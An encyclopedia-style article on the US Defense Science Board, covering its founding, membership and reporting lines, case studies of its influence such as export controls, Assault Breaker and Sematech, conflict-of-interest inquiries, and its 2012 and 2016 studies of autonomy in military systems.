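# The Defense Science Board and its studies of autonomy in US military systems

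## Founding, membership and reporting line, 1956 to 2018

The Defense Science Board was a committee of outside experts that advised the US Secretary of Defense on science and technology from 1956 to 2026. Its members worked elsewhere or had retired, and they advised mostly through written studies. Its 2012 and 2016 studies of autonomy became the Department of Defense's best-known work on the subject. In 2016 the board defined autonomy as delegating a decision to an entity authorized to act within specific boundaries. In early 2026 the department, by then calling itself the Department of War, merged the board into a new Science, Technology and Innovation Board.

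The board could only advise. Its influence came from its members' standing and from the official who received its reports, and both changed considerably between 1956 and 2018.

### Founding

The idea for the board came from the second Hoover Commission, which reviewed the organization of the executive branch under former president Herbert Hoover. Its subcommittee on military research delivered the *Subcommittee report on research activities in Department of Defense* in 1955. Mervin Kelly, then president of Bell Labs, led the commission's work on research, according to *Defense Science Board Celebrates 50 Years*, a 2006 anniversary announcement. The subcommittee thought the Pentagon was neglecting basic science. By its figures, reported in Physics Today's *defense department research*, the Pentagon spent about $20 million a year on basic research, out of some $1.4 billion for all research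 and development. The Atomic Energy Commission spent about $40 million on basic research, and the subcommittee judged its balance better.

The Defense Science Board's *History of the DSB* reproduces the recommendation that led to the board's creation. The Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Development was to appoint a standing committee of "outstanding basic and applied scientists" who would report directly to him. They would periodically survey what new scientific knowledge offered for "radically new weapons systems". Reviewing existing programs was not part of their task.

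The board first met on 20 September 1956, under Howard Robertson of the California Institute of Technology. Its first assignment, which followed from the subcommittee's complaint, covered the program and administration of basic research, along with component research and the advancement of technology. Clifford Furnas, the assistant secretary, approved the board's charter on 31 December. Under the charter, the board advised Furnas's office, not the Secretary of Defense.

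Eleven of the original 25 seats went to the chairs of technical advisory panels that already served the assistant secretary. Three went to the chairs of the Army, Navy and Air Force senior advisory committees, three to the heads of the National Bureau of Standards, the National Science Foundation and the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NASA's predecessor), and one to the president of the National Academy of Sciences. The other seven were at-large seats for people from the scientific and technical community. Eighteen of the 25 members therefore sat ex officio, meaning because of another post, and the early board largely brought together existing advisers.

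The board moved up a level in 1957, when the Defense Department combined two assistant secretaries' offices. The board then advised the Secretary through the Assistant Secretary for Research and Engineering. Membership rose to 28, with new ex officio seats for the chairs of the President's Science Advisory Committee and of a Pentagon committee on guided missiles. Another charter, in November 1959, adapted the board to the new and more powerful post of Director of Defense Research and Engineering and provided for eight at-large members.

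### The board's 1960 report on scientific advice

By 1960 the Pentagon had more scientific advice than it could keep track of. The Director alone had about 600 consultants and a set of standing panels, and the President and each military service had their own advisers. A task group of three board members, under Elmer Engstrom, spent that summer interviewing the department's research officials. The full Defense Science Board approved the resulting *Report of the Task Group on Structure of Scientific and Engineering Advice* (1960) in September.

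Engstrom's group wanted the board to deal with policy and long-range planning, and to advise on specific weapons only in as much detail as the Secretary's and the Director's offices needed. The group also wanted the board to take up the management of research, which the interviews had shown to be in trouble, and to report at the level of the Secretary. It proposed an executive committee of eight that would meet between full sessions and could act on problems the board raised itself as well as those officials sent.

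The proposed membership reversed the 1956 arrangement. Ten people would sit ex officio, six from other advisory committees and four from the science agencies and the National Academy. Up to 20 would sit at large for no more than four years, and most would then have to wait a year before reappointment. The panel chairs would lose their block of seats because the group wanted to abolish most of the panels, keeping those on materials, electronic components and the sciences. Temporary groups would do the work instead. Before forming one, the Director's office was to check that its own staff could not handle the problem. Each temporary group would disband after delivering its recommendations. A Pentagon directive of 10 April 1961 put the report into effect, and the board worked through temporary groups from then on.

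The report's idea of independence was also very different from the later one. At-large members were to take an overall view but also "represent the interests of the respective Offices" under the Director, each keeping in touch with a particular office and its problems. Engstrom's covering letter mentioned that the three authors ran technical programs in the communications, chemical and missile industries. Engstrom gave this as a reason to trust them, because it made them alert to tensions in defense research and free of "politic" conservatism. Half a century later, the board's charters required members to represent no particular point of view, and a job in the missile industry was a matter for ethics lawyers to review.

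### Members and how they got there

By 2006 the board had 42 members. In later years, the number of people serving often differed from the ceiling in the charter. The charter notice in the Federal Register (2010), the government's daily journal of official notices, allowed 45 members and 12 senior fellows. That September, the American Institute of Physics's *Defense Science Board to Review Basic Research* (2010) counted 32 members and seven ex officio members. The charter notice in the Federal Register (2014) set the ceiling at 50. For 2016, the Defense Science Board's anniversary booklet lists 48 members and seven more ex officio. The ceiling was still 50 in the Federal Register's *Charter Renewal of Department of Defense Federal Advisory Committees* (2018) and fell to 40 in the Defense Science Board's *DSB Charter* of 2022.

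The board grew from 25 seats in 1956 to 55 in 2016, and its composition changed even more. At-large members held seven seats in 1956, while people appointed in their own right held 48 in 2016. The other seven seats in 2016 went to the chairs of other defense advisory committees, one for each of the three services and one each for policy, business, health and innovation. The heads of the civilian science agencies no longer had seats.

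Craig Fields, the board's chair in 2016 and a former director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, said the members were retired senior defense and intelligence officials, senior executives from the defense industry, retired admirals and generals, and university professors, all unpaid (Pellerin 2016, *DoD Leadership Commemorates 60 Years of Defense Science Board Counsel*). Six of the 48 names in the booklet carry a retired general's or admiral's rank. Past members include Norris Bradbury and Harold Agnew, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory; Robert Noyce, a founder of Intel; and William Perry and Ashton Carter, who both became Secretary of Defense. The members' inside knowledge of the department made their advice usable, but it also meant that many of them had worked for the department or sold to it.

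The Secretary or Deputy Secretary appointed members for one to four years and renewed each appointment annually. New members had often worked on a study panel first. The Defense Science Board's *DSB Newsletter* (2005) called this "a desirable prerequisite to membership" because it let both the board and the candidate find out whether the candidate was suitable.

A plan accompanying the 2022 charter describes how members were selected. The under secretary who sponsored the board asked its staff and senior Pentagon officials, both career and political, to suggest candidates. The board's federal officer shortened the list. The under secretary then reviewed it with the Pentagon's White House liaison, seeking a balance between the candidates' credentials and the subjects coming up for study. Lawyers and the department's advisory committee manager checked the list before it was submitted for approval.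 The under secretary, who also set the board's questions, therefore had considerable influence over its membership.

### Studies and the law on advisory committees

A task force was a temporary panel of board members and other experts that studied one question and reported to the board. A summer study was a larger annual study whose panels met together in the summer to agree on findings and recommendations. Each study began with terms of reference, a signed memo in which a senior Pentagon official commissioned the study, set its questions and named its chairs. This official, called the sponsor, also received the study's report.

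Carter wrote one such memo in 2010, when he was Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics. It created a task force on basic research, which had been the subject of the board's first assignment in 1956. Fields and Lydia Thomas chaired the task force, the board's fifth that year. Carter asked, among other things, whether the work the department funded as basic research was actually basic, and how well the department's branches judged its quality.

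Summer studies took members away from Washington. A Defense Science Board (1967) report came out of a ten-day meeting in Williamstown, Massachusetts, held jointly with the National Academy of Sciences. Fifty years later, the summer study on long-range weapons met for two weeks in Irvine, California, according to a Federal Register (2017) notice. The full board met in the same building on 9 and 11 August, as the panels were finishing, and all the Irvine sessions were closed to the public.

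The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 set the rules for committees of outsiders that advise the executive branch. Each committee had to have a charter and a fairly balanced membership, announce its meetings, and accept written statements from the public. The department had to renew the board's charter every two years. A federal employee, the designated federal officer, called the board's meetings, approved the agendas and had to attend each meeting from start to finish.

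Under the charters, a task force could not speak for the board or report directly to the Pentagon. It brought its findings to the full board, which discussed them and voted. The result was usually a set of briefings and a written report with findings, recommendations and a suggested plan for carrying them out. Task forces had more privacy than the board. Under the 2022 charter, full notice and openness rules might apply to a task force only if most of the board's members sat on it.

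In practice, meetings were closed to the public fairly often. A separate law, the Government in the Sunshine Act, lets agencies close meetings that deal with classified matters. The Federal Register's *Defense Science Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2018) covers one such meeting, held on 16 and 17 May of that year. The under secretary, after consulting the department's lawyers, determined in writing that classified and unclassified material were too "intertwined" to separate, and closed both days. The department also waived the usual 15 days' notice, citing circumstances beyond its control, and published the notice on 18 May, the day after the meeting ended. The notice invited written statements but said that any received less than three days before the meeting might not be considered until later.

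Most members served as special government employees, who are outside experts appointed to part-time federal service and bound by federal ethics rules. Advisory committees can also seat representatives, who speak openly for a company or an interest group, but the Pentagon used them only when a statute required it. An executive from a defense contractor therefore sat on the board as an individual, who owed the government a personal judgment free from conflict of interest and had to complete any financial disclosure the ethics rules required.

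The 2010 and 2014 charters added a further safeguard. The board was not meant to advise on individual procurements, and nobody could give it a task that would involve a member "personally and substantially" in a specific one. It could not help choose between bidders, but it could still tell the department that it bought a whole class of equipment badly or lacked a kind of weapon it needed. The Federation of American Scientists' list of reports, *Defense Science Board*, includes *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003) and *Future Strategic Strike Forces* (2004). A member's company could still gain or lose from a general recommendation, and the board relied on the ethics rules to address that.

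### The reporting line

The board's sponsor changed whenever the Pentagon reorganized its research and buying offices.

| From | Official through whom the board reported | That official's business |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Assistant Secretary for Research and Development (the board advised this official directly) | Research and development |
| 1957 | Assistant Secretary for Research and Engineering | Research and engineering |
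| 1959 | Director of Defense Research and Engineering, with the title of under secretary from 1978 | Research and engineering |
| 1986 | Under Secretary for Acquisition, later for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics | Research, production, procurement and logistics |
| 2018 | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Research and engineering |

The board's own accounts differ on whether a law created the acquisition post in 1986 or the department retitled the old research post. The effect on the board was the same either way, and its report *Technology Base Management* (December 1987) went to the Secretary through the Under Secretary for Acquisition.

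For the next three decades the board's sponsor was the under secretary in charge of Pentagon purchasing, who also oversaw research, production and logistics. The charters of 2010 and 2014 authorized the under secretary to act on the board's advice. The office that received advice on how the department should develop, test or buy a type of system could therefore make it policy itself. Both autonomy studies date from these years. The bar on advising about individual procurements mattered most under this arrangement, because defense executives on the board were advising the official who bought from their industry.

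In February 2018, as an act of Congress required, the Department of Defense split the office that the board reported to between two under secretaries, one for research and engineering and the other for acquisition and sustainment. The board stayed with the under secretary for research and engineering, who could redirect laboratories and start new lines of work. Recommendations about production or maintenance needed the support of the other under secretary or the military services.

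The board stayed in touch with acquisition officials. At its closed two-day meeting in May 2018, Michael Griffin, the new research under secretary, spoke first, and the acquisition chiefs of the Air Force, Navy and Army then briefed the members on modernization. Much of the remaining time went to a task Griffin had set. Ten groups of members each reported on one technology, including hypersonics, directed energy, quantum computing and microelectronics. Ruth David led the group on artificial intelligence and machine learning.

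## What the board's advice changed, and disputes over its independence, 1956 to 2009

In its sixtieth-anniversary booklet, the Defense Science Board claimed a "rich history of identifying new technologies and applications" that strengthened national security. For two studies from 1976 and one from 1987, there is enough evidence to test this claim by comparing the board's advice with later government decisions. After each study, the government did at least part of what the board had advised, but it is harder to establish how much of this was because of the board.

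### Technology exports, 1976

In the mid-1970s, US officials judged applications to export advanced goods to Communist countries case by case. The Director of Defense Research and Engineering and the assistant secretary for international security affairs asked the Defense Science Board how technology exports affected US defense. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, chaired the task force that produced *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976). Its four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics.

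All four concluded that design and manufacturing know-how mattered far more than finished products. Building a buyer a factory and training its engineers taught it how to make a product, which a sale alone usually did not, and nobody could take that knowledge back. Bucy's group wanted controls to concentrate on know-how, on products that came with detailed instruction in their use or upkeep, and on "keystone" equipment, such as the one specialized machine a country needed to complete a production line. Products without direct military significance could be sold without controls. The group would refuse a technology that gave the receiving country a revolutionary advance but might approve one that gave it an incremental advance. It did not trust buyers' promises to use know-how only for civilian purposes.

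The Secretary of Defense issued an interim policy on technology exports in August 1977, and Congress passed the Export Administration Act in 1979. The Act defined technology as the know-how for designing and making goods, "but not the goods themselves". It also required the Defense Department to list militarily critical technologies, with priority for know-how, keystone equipment, and goods accompanied by sophisticated operating knowledge. These categories match the task force's almost word for word, which is stronger evidence of its influence than similar aims would be.

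The task force's membership makes it harder to judge how much credit it deserves. Eight of its 14 members were government officials, from the Pentagon, the CIA, the Commerce Department and the White House. They could help turn the group's ideas into policy, but some may have held those ideas before they joined. The other six worked for companies, two of them for Texas Instruments. Looser rules on products would help such companies sell abroad, and tighter rules on know-how would hold back foreign competitors.

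### Soviet armor, 1976

That August, a summer study led by Charles Fowler met in San Diego for two weeks to examine how NATO could stop a massive armored attack in central Europe without nuclear weapons. The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had about three tanks for every NATO tank.

The Defense Science Board's *Conventional Counterforce Against a Pact Attack* (1977) drew on a model of combat that Frederick Lanchester had published in 1916. In the model, a force's strength equals the effectiveness of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. If 100 units fight 50 equally good ones to the finish, the larger side loses only about 14 percent of its force. If Soviet tanks outnumbered NATO tanks three to one, each NATO tank would have to be nine times as effective for the two sides to be equal. Fowler's group found it hard to imagine a tank that good. It proposed using airborne radar and other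 sensors to find Soviet forces on the roads, and striking them there before they could use their weapons. It also wanted faster work on small, cheap warheads that could steer themselves to a vehicle.

The group made three main recommendations. NATO should improve its warning and command systems. The Pentagon should develop joint systems for managing the battle and directing Army and Air Force weapons, and should set up an office to work on disrupting enemy communications. Malcolm Currie, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, heard the findings at the end of the summer study. By the time the board forwarded the written report in January 1977, he had created the office and commissioned another task force to support it.

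Fowler considered the joint systems the most important recommendation. They were also the hardest to carry out, because they cut across the military services. Solomon Buchsbaum, the board's chair, told the Secretary of Defense that they would need the Secretary's personal involvement.

In 1978 DARPA began Assault Breaker, a program that tested much of this idea. The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, described the program's purpose in *Decisions To Be Made in Charting Future of DOD's Assault Breaker* (1981) as attacking moving armored vehicles far behind enemy lines with weapons launched from a distance. At the time only piloted aircraft could do that without nuclear weapons. According to DARPA's *Assault Breaker*, the program laid the foundation for several later systems, including the JSTARS surveillance aircraft.

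War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy* lists the summer study among several behind these developments, along with a report from Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. DARPA staff had been discussing the central idea since 1975 and had commissioned the Lincoln report. The board therefore endorsed an idea the Pentagon was already considering. One member of the summer study worked for Martin Marietta and had briefed DARPA on a missile for the same job. The company later supplied one of the two missiles that DARPA tested.

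Buchsbaum was right to worry about the services. In 1981, GAO found that the department still faced major decisions before it could commit large resources to Assault Breaker. The Army and the Air Force each gave priority to their own programs, and the radar aircraft did not reach the field until the 1991 Gulf War. The board returned to the subject in its 2017 summer study in Irvine, which the Defense Science Board's *DSB Reports* lists with "Assault Breaker II" in the title. Doubleday (2019), in *DARPA advancing 'Assault Breaker II' to test technologies underpinning multi-domain operations*, reported that DARPA was pursuing a program of that name, modeled on the original but aimed at Russia and China.

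### Semiconductors, 1987

In December 1985 Donald Hicks, then the under secretary for research and engineering, asked the board whether US forces were coming to depend on foreign computer chips. Hicks had served on Bucy's airframe subcommittee while he was a Northrop executive. Norman Augustine, president of Martin Marietta and a former chair of the board, led the new task force, which heard from some 50 experts over about ten months.

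The Defense Science Board's *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987) argued that US forces relied on better technology to beat larger armies, and that this technology relied on chips. Staying ahead in chips required high-volume production, which only the commercial market could support, and US companies were losing that market to Japan. In little more than a decade, US companies that sold chips to others had gone from making nearly 100 percent of the most advanced memory chips to making less than 5 percent. The Pentagon could not reverse this by buying more, because it accounted for less than a tenth of world chip sales.

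Augustine's group therefore wanted the department to support a manufacturing institute run by a consortium of US companies. The companies would put in about $250 million at the start, and the department would pay about $200 million a year for five years. The institute would develop production methods, make some chips for the department and sell others in limited numbers. The group also recommended eight university centers, at a cost of about $50 million a year, and more military research on chips.

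The result was Sematech, a consortium of US chipmakers. *The Tunnel at the End of the Light*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces it to the board's "key recommendation". The Reagan administration at first opposed a consortium as inappropriate industrial policy, but Congress passed a bill and Reagan signed it. The article's co-author Richard Van Atta had provided technical support to Augustine's task force, so the article is not wholly independent. The timing supports its account, though, since the board published its proposal in February 1987 and by September the Congressional Budget Office was analyzing a detailed plan for Congress. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) recorded Defense Department payments of $100 million in fiscal 1988 and a similar amount in 1989.

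Industry had also been pressing for help, and several of its leaders worked on the board's study. Executives from IBM, Texas Instruments, Motorola, Intel and AT&T advised the task force, and the president of an existing chip research consortium was a full member. The board added a military argument to the industry's case and got the Pentagon's attention for it, but the case also reached Congress in other ways.

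Sematech also differed from the institute the board had proposed. It received about half as much federal money each year. Augustine's group had wanted the department to place its own researchers at the institute and take a share of the chips, but Congress gave the department little say in Sematech's projects. In the budget office's study, *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, Webre (1987) expected the individual companies to keep full-scale production. Webre thought the military would gain over the long term, but that the effects on national security would be "less direct and less immediate" than those on manufacturing. Sematech's chairman told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that the project was "not defense oriented".

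The Defense Department needed small batches of specialized chips, while Sematech worked on the standard kind its members sold in bulk. The department and the consortium also paid for new US machines to print circuits on chips, but leading US chipmakers preferred to keep buying from Nikon and Canon of Japan, as *Issues in Science and Technology* recounts. In 1994, Sematech's board decided to take no more federal money after fiscal 1996, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The Defense Science Board returned to the subject of chips in *Ensuring Microelectronics Superiority* (2022).

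### Why influence is hard to prove

In all three cases, the board's influence is hard to isolate because it could only advise, and others made the decisions for their own reasons. Congress wanted to save an industry, and DARPA already had a concept it wanted to test. Nobody can know whether Sematech would have appeared without Augustine's 1987 report.

This is worse because an official who leaned towards a policy could commission a study of it. A favorable report then gave that official an argument to use with the Secretary or with Congress. Such a report affected the policy's chances more than the official's opinion.

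Sometimes the members had also made up their minds before a study began. One panel proposed changes to the law on competition for federal contracts, including letting the department buy from selected, qualified suppliers instead of opening every contract to all. GAO's *Defense Science Board Recommended Changes to the Act* found that six of the panel's 14 members had already worked to change the same law for the Packard Commission, a presidential panel on defense management. The board meant its study to continue that effort. The panel relied on professional and legal opinion and presented no evidence of the need for the changes or their likely effects. GAO still saw no reason to question the panel's balance, because one of the panel's chairs had looked for people with both government and industry experience.

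Much of the remaining evidence is secret. The department kept the 1976 armor study classified until December 2012, and the released copy still has passages and many participants' names blacked out. For several later studies, the board's list of reports gives the public only executive summaries, and the full versions are on a classified network. Outsiders can rarely compare all of the board's advice with everything the department did. Successes are also easier to find than failures, because a program that goes ahead produces budgets and histories, while rejected advice may leave only the report.

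### Conflict-of-interest inquiries

The industry ties of Augustine's advisers were a familiar problem by 1987. In 1982, GAO had examined a task force that had to consider whether the Pentagon should continue its policy of standardizing the computers built into weapons and other military systems. The Pentagon had followed the principles of a draft instruction on the policy since 1978, although the instruction was not yet formally in force. More than 25 companies held contracts that fitted the policy to some degree.

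GAO's *Objectivity of the Defense Science Board's Task Force on Embedded Computer Resources* (1982) found that seven of the 11 members had financial interests in one or more companies with standardization contracts. Most members came from consulting firms or from computer companies working for the military. The Defense Department had applied its conflict-of-interest criteria narrowly and had not reviewed all the financial disclosure forms on time. GAO also objected that, although experts disagreed sharply about standardization, the department had not made sure that all sides got a proper hearing on the task force.

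The Pentagon's inspector general then investigated the whole board and in July 1983 recommended changes to bring it into line with the Federal Advisory Committee Act and the department's ethics rules. Senators Robert Byrd and David Pryor asked for a check on the results. GAO's *Followup Review of Department of Defense Actions to Correct Problems* (1984) described a stricter test, under which the department asked whether a task force's work could have a "direct and predictable effect" on a company in which a member had a financial interest, even if the advice was general. If a member's interest in a major contractor overlapped with the task force's subject, the member had to give up the interest or stay out of the matter. The board's executive secretary also had to judge in advance how likely each new topic was to cause conflicts of interest.

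GAO read the disclosure statements of all 24 members of three new task forces and found no apparent conflicts. It cautioned that this was limited evidence, because the three topics were broad and posed less of a problem than the computer study had. Under the new test, the department kept an employee of a major computer contractor off a study of supercomputers. It let the chair of a study on fire support for amphibious landings stay, although the chair's company made parts for weapons that the study might affect. The department's lawyers had decided that this interest was too small to compromise the chair's judgment and prepared a formal waiver.

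The semiconductor study came two years later. In his memo, Hicks declared that its subject did not involve "particular matters" under the criminal law on conflicts of interest, which bars federal employees from acting on specific matters that affect their own finances. The task force, whose advisers included chipmakers' executives, recommended $200 million a year for a consortium of chipmakers. This funding would almost certainly have affected those executives' companies directly and predictably. Augustine anticipated the objection when he submitted the report, and argued that a benefit to commercial chip companies would be an "unfortunate basis" for refusing something that national defense needed.

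GAO's *DOD Compliance With the Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1988), which covered the Department of Defense's senior scientific committees, found that the department had carried out most of the earlier recommendations. But the committees still had no written criteria for balancing their panels, and the department did not always review conflicts of interest adequately. In 1990 the department's Office of Inspector General noted that neither it nor GAO had ever reviewed the management of all the department's advisory committees together. The department had begun its own checks and completed 19 in 1989.

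The department defended these ties by arguing that people without them often lacked current knowledge. Hicks asked for an industrial group on the chip study so that the board would hear from organizations "intimately involved" in day-to-day production. Augustine's task force similarly argued that without the industry, universities could not develop and keep the skills involved. The department's argument is a serious one in a field where the newest methods are company secrets. It justifies hearing from contractors, but it does not explain why seven of 11 seats should go to people with money at stake, or why a panel should lack members who disagree with the policy under review. The supercomputer study also suggests that the department could leave out an interested company's employee when it chose to.

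### The tanker study, 2004

The board became involved in a dispute over a large Air Force procurement of refueling planes. Congress had authorized the Air Force to lease up to 100 Boeing 767s as tankers. In *Tanker Lease Proposal* (2005), Senator John McCain, a leading opponent, described the authorization as a $30 billion rider that appropriators had slipped into a spending bill "behind closed doors". The Air Force argued that corrosion in its old KC-135E tankers made replacement urgent.

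On 1 February 2004 Paul Wolfowitz, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked the board for an independent analysis of the old planes' condition. The Congressional Research Service (2004) reported that the department would neither lease nor buy until it had the board's report and the results of an investigation into possible improprieties by Boeing executives. The Federal Register's *Defense Science Board; Meeting* (2004) announced that the task force would meet in closed session in March at a consulting firm's offices in Arlington, Virginia.

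By May the task force had rejected the Air Force's claim of urgency. The Daily Herald's *767 fuel tanker deal takes another hit* (2004) quoted its finding that corrosion was "manageable". The department could refurbish the planes and put off major spending if it accepted higher maintenance costs. On 25 May the Pentagon announced that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had postponed any decision on new tankers until November. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (2004) reported that Rumsfeld had based the delay on the board's report. Few of the board's studies are so clearly linked to a decision, although the department was holding back before the report arrived.

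Critics of the lease welcomed the finding but questioned how the department had assembled the task force. An article in Military Aerospace Technology called the study perhaps the most notable of several independent analyses against the Air Force's plan, but said the department had been late in vetting the members for conflicts of interest involving industry. The task force's conclusion went against Boeing, which makes a bias towards that company unlikely but does not rule out other interests, since a delay could also help Boeing's competitors.

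The board's technical judgment also met opposition. According to The Spokesman-Review, a National Defense University report criticized how the Air Force had pursued the lease but agreed with the service about the urgency, arguing that replacing the fleet would take 30 years and had to begin at once.

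## How the autonomy studies were commissioned, written and used, 2004 to 2024

In February 2004, the Defense Science Board issued a study of unmanned aircraft, a forerunner of its 2012 and 2016 studies of autonomy across all kinds of military systems. The board published both later reports with lists of members and briefers, so outsiders can follow each one from the commissioning memo to the Defense Department's response.

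### The 2012 task force

Ashton Carter, then the under secretary for acquisition, commissioned the earlier of the two studies on 29 March 2010. His terms of reference, which appear in the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), set nine tasks and named two chairs: Robin Murphy, a robotics researcher at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, a nonprofit engineering laboratory.

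The panel had 12 members, including the chairs. Five worked at civilian universities and three at the defense contractors Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems. Two worked for the government, at DARPA and the Air Force Academy. The remaining two were Shields and a retired admiral who worked as a consultant. The panel also had two senior advisers, one from Northrop Grumman and one from the University of Virginia.

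The panel heard 24 briefings. Sixteen came from the military services and other Pentagon bodies, and six from companies: Northrop Grumman, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Boeing, QinetiQ and General Dynamics. A private consultant described DARPA's programs, and the trade association for unmanned vehicles spoke about removing "systemic barriers" to autonomous systems, a phrase Carter had also used. No briefer came from a university, a human rights group or an arms control group.

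Murphy and Shields finished gathering information in October 2011 and submitted their report on 11 June 2012. They addressed their memo to the under secretary, although under the charter a task force could report only to the board. On 19 July the board's chair forwarded the report, endorsed all its findings and urged the under secretary to adopt its recommendations. The report became public about six weeks later, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*. The process had taken almost two and a half years.

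### How the commission shaped the answer

Carter favored more autonomy from the start. He asked the panel to find opportunities for "more aggressive application of autonomy" and to look for "missed opportunities" and "failures of imagination". He also wanted a roadmap for achieving the battlefield potential of autonomous systems as quickly and efficiently as possible. He did not ask whether the department already relied on autonomy too much, and the panel concluded that the department underused it.

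There was some evidence for this. The panel found that the department inconsistently used functions that already worked, such as automatic takeoff and landing, and automatic return to base after a lost radio link. A panel given a neutral commission could have found the same, though it might have spent more time on whether each missing function was worth adding.

Carter also asked what new vulnerabilities widespread autonomy might create and how adversaries might use it. The panel replied that most US experience came from wars in which nobody challenged American control of the air and warned of jamming, cyberattacks and physical attacks. It criticized the department for rushing unmanned systems to war without enough training and for letting them bypass formal testing. It also linked new kinds of failure in more autonomous systems to deaths from friendly fire.

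The panel was most independent in judging studies that the department had paid for. Several of these had ranked machines by "levels of autonomy", on scales that ran from full human control to very little. The panel called these scales counterproductive. A drone might steer itself while a person decided what its camera should watch, which would put it at two levels at once. The scales also drew designers' attention to the computer, when the harder problem was how the computer and its operator would share the work.

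The panel wanted designers to decide openly which tasks to give the computer and how the division of work should change during a mission, and to state the drawbacks of each choice. For example, a system that finds the best answer in familiar conditions may fail badly in unfamiliar ones.

The panel also wanted the services to develop autonomy software separately from the vehicle, and each service to start at least one open software project. This advice would probably have weakened vehicle makers' control over later upgrades, so the panel members from Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman evidently did not dictate it. But half the panel came from universities and a nonprofit laboratory, which stood to gain from some of the advice. In a June briefing, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, Murphy and Shields (2012) proposed that the government draw on academia, nonprofit laboratories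 and industry to strengthen its technical skills.

### What the department did with the 2012 report

The clearest documented use of the report was in a Pentagon research plan, which Jon Bornstein presented at an industry conference in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015). Bornstein led a group that coordinated autonomy research across the department. He began by listing the report's framework, its proposal to separate software from vehicles and its call for new testing methods. Testing was one of the plan's four research areas, and he described it partly in the board's own words, as work on "the unique challenges of autonomy".

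Officials had therefore read the report and adopted some of its language, but its effect on their spending is harder to show. The president's budget for fiscal 2015 included $149 million for autonomy research across the department, about $9 million of it apparently for testing. The department had similar coordinating groups in other fields, including cybersecurity, so it might have coordinated autonomy research without the board's advice.

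The department also issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012, about four months after the under secretary received the board's report. The timing allows for some influence, but little else suggests it. Carter had not asked the panel for rules on lethal force, and the board's 2016 report attributed the directive to the department's own policy review. The directive also divides weapons into three types according to the human operator's role, which looks more like the schemes the panel had rejected than like the panel's own framework.

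### The 2016 summer study

In November 2014 Frank Kendall, Carter's successor as under secretary, asked the board to identify the "science, engineering, and policy problems" that hindered wider use of autonomy. Like Carter, Kendall assumed that wider use was desirable. Ruth David, who would lead the board's group on artificial intelligence in 2018, chaired the study with Paul Nielsen, a retired Air Force general at the Software Engineering Institute. Their report, *Summer Study on Autonomy* (Defense Science Board, 2016), was public by 25 August 2016, when *Defense Science Board Recommends Strategies to Increase DoD Adoption of Autonomous Systems* (Hoffman, 2016) covered it.

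| | 2012 task force | 2016 summer study |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | 29 March 2010 | November 2014 |
| End of information gathering | October 2011 | August 2015 |
| Co-chairs' memo | 11 June 2012 | 9 June 2016 |
| Board chair's endorsement | 19 July 2012 | 10 June 2016 |
| Public release | About six weeks after the endorsement | By 25 August 2016 |
| Members, including chairs | 12 | 59 |

Five of the 12 members of the 2012 panel served again, including both chairs. The new members included people from Amazon, Google and IBM, and Boeing and Lockheed each had one person on the study. The report describes 15 of the 59 people on the study only as private consultants, so readers cannot tell who their clients were. Craig Fields endorsed the report as the board's chair but was also a member of the study, so his endorsement was a weak check on its quality.

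Only four of the 25 briefers came from companies: IBM, Northrop Grumman, Israel Aerospace Industries and Rolls-Royce Marine. Kendall, the study's sponsor, set its question, briefed the group in person and received its report. Robert Work, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, also briefed the group in person.

David and Nielsen's main conclusion was that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value. They admitted that this was hard to quantify and gave no threshold. Much of their evidence was commercial, including investment in start-ups, progress on self-driving vehicles, and Amazon's use of warehouse robots. This was good evidence that adversaries could get the same technology, but weaker evidence of military value because, as the group pointed out, companies can often simplify a machine's surroundings and rarely face an enemy trying to defeat it.

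The group also defined autonomy more narrowly than the 2012 panel, which had included automatic functions. Under the 2016 definition, a machine that only followed fixed rules was automated, while an autonomous machine had to choose between courses of action. Some functions that the 2012 panel had called underused, such as flying between preset points, might no longer have counted as autonomy.

The report made 26 recommendations, each addressed to one or more named offices. Eleven concerned how the department designed, tested, bought and governed autonomous systems and trained people to work with them. Ten proposed experiments with near-term military uses, and five set longer-range research problems. David and Nielsen avoided proposing major new programs because budgets were tight, and they considered the 11 general changes far more important than any single program.

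Some recommendations also included cost estimates. One was for a six-year series of contests, at an estimated $60 million, to develop military vehicles that could keep working during a cyberattack. Another was to spend $25 million a year on software that could produce a new plan for air attacks within an hour. The existing process took 12 hours for the main plan alone.

The study group recommended in several places that the department make more use of federally funded research centers and university-affiliated laboratories, both to build prototypes and for "red teaming", in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. At least 14 of the group's 59 members came from such institutions, including six from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. Their experience was relevant, but the recommendations could also bring work to their employers.

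### Two recommendations and their results

In Recommendation 9, David and Nielsen's group asked the Deputy Secretary to create an executive committee of senior officials from the services and defense agencies. The committee would oversee autonomous systems, make sure the services had money for early demonstrations and purchases, and settle policy problems. The group also considered a central office, like the one that had worked to counter improvised bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, but preferred a committee because central offices had struggled to hand their projects over to the services. The department had already used a committee of this kind for stealth technology and had another for electronic warfare.

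Work was still Deputy Secretary when the report came out, so the recommendation went to someone who knew the study. It is unclear whether he or any successor created the committee.

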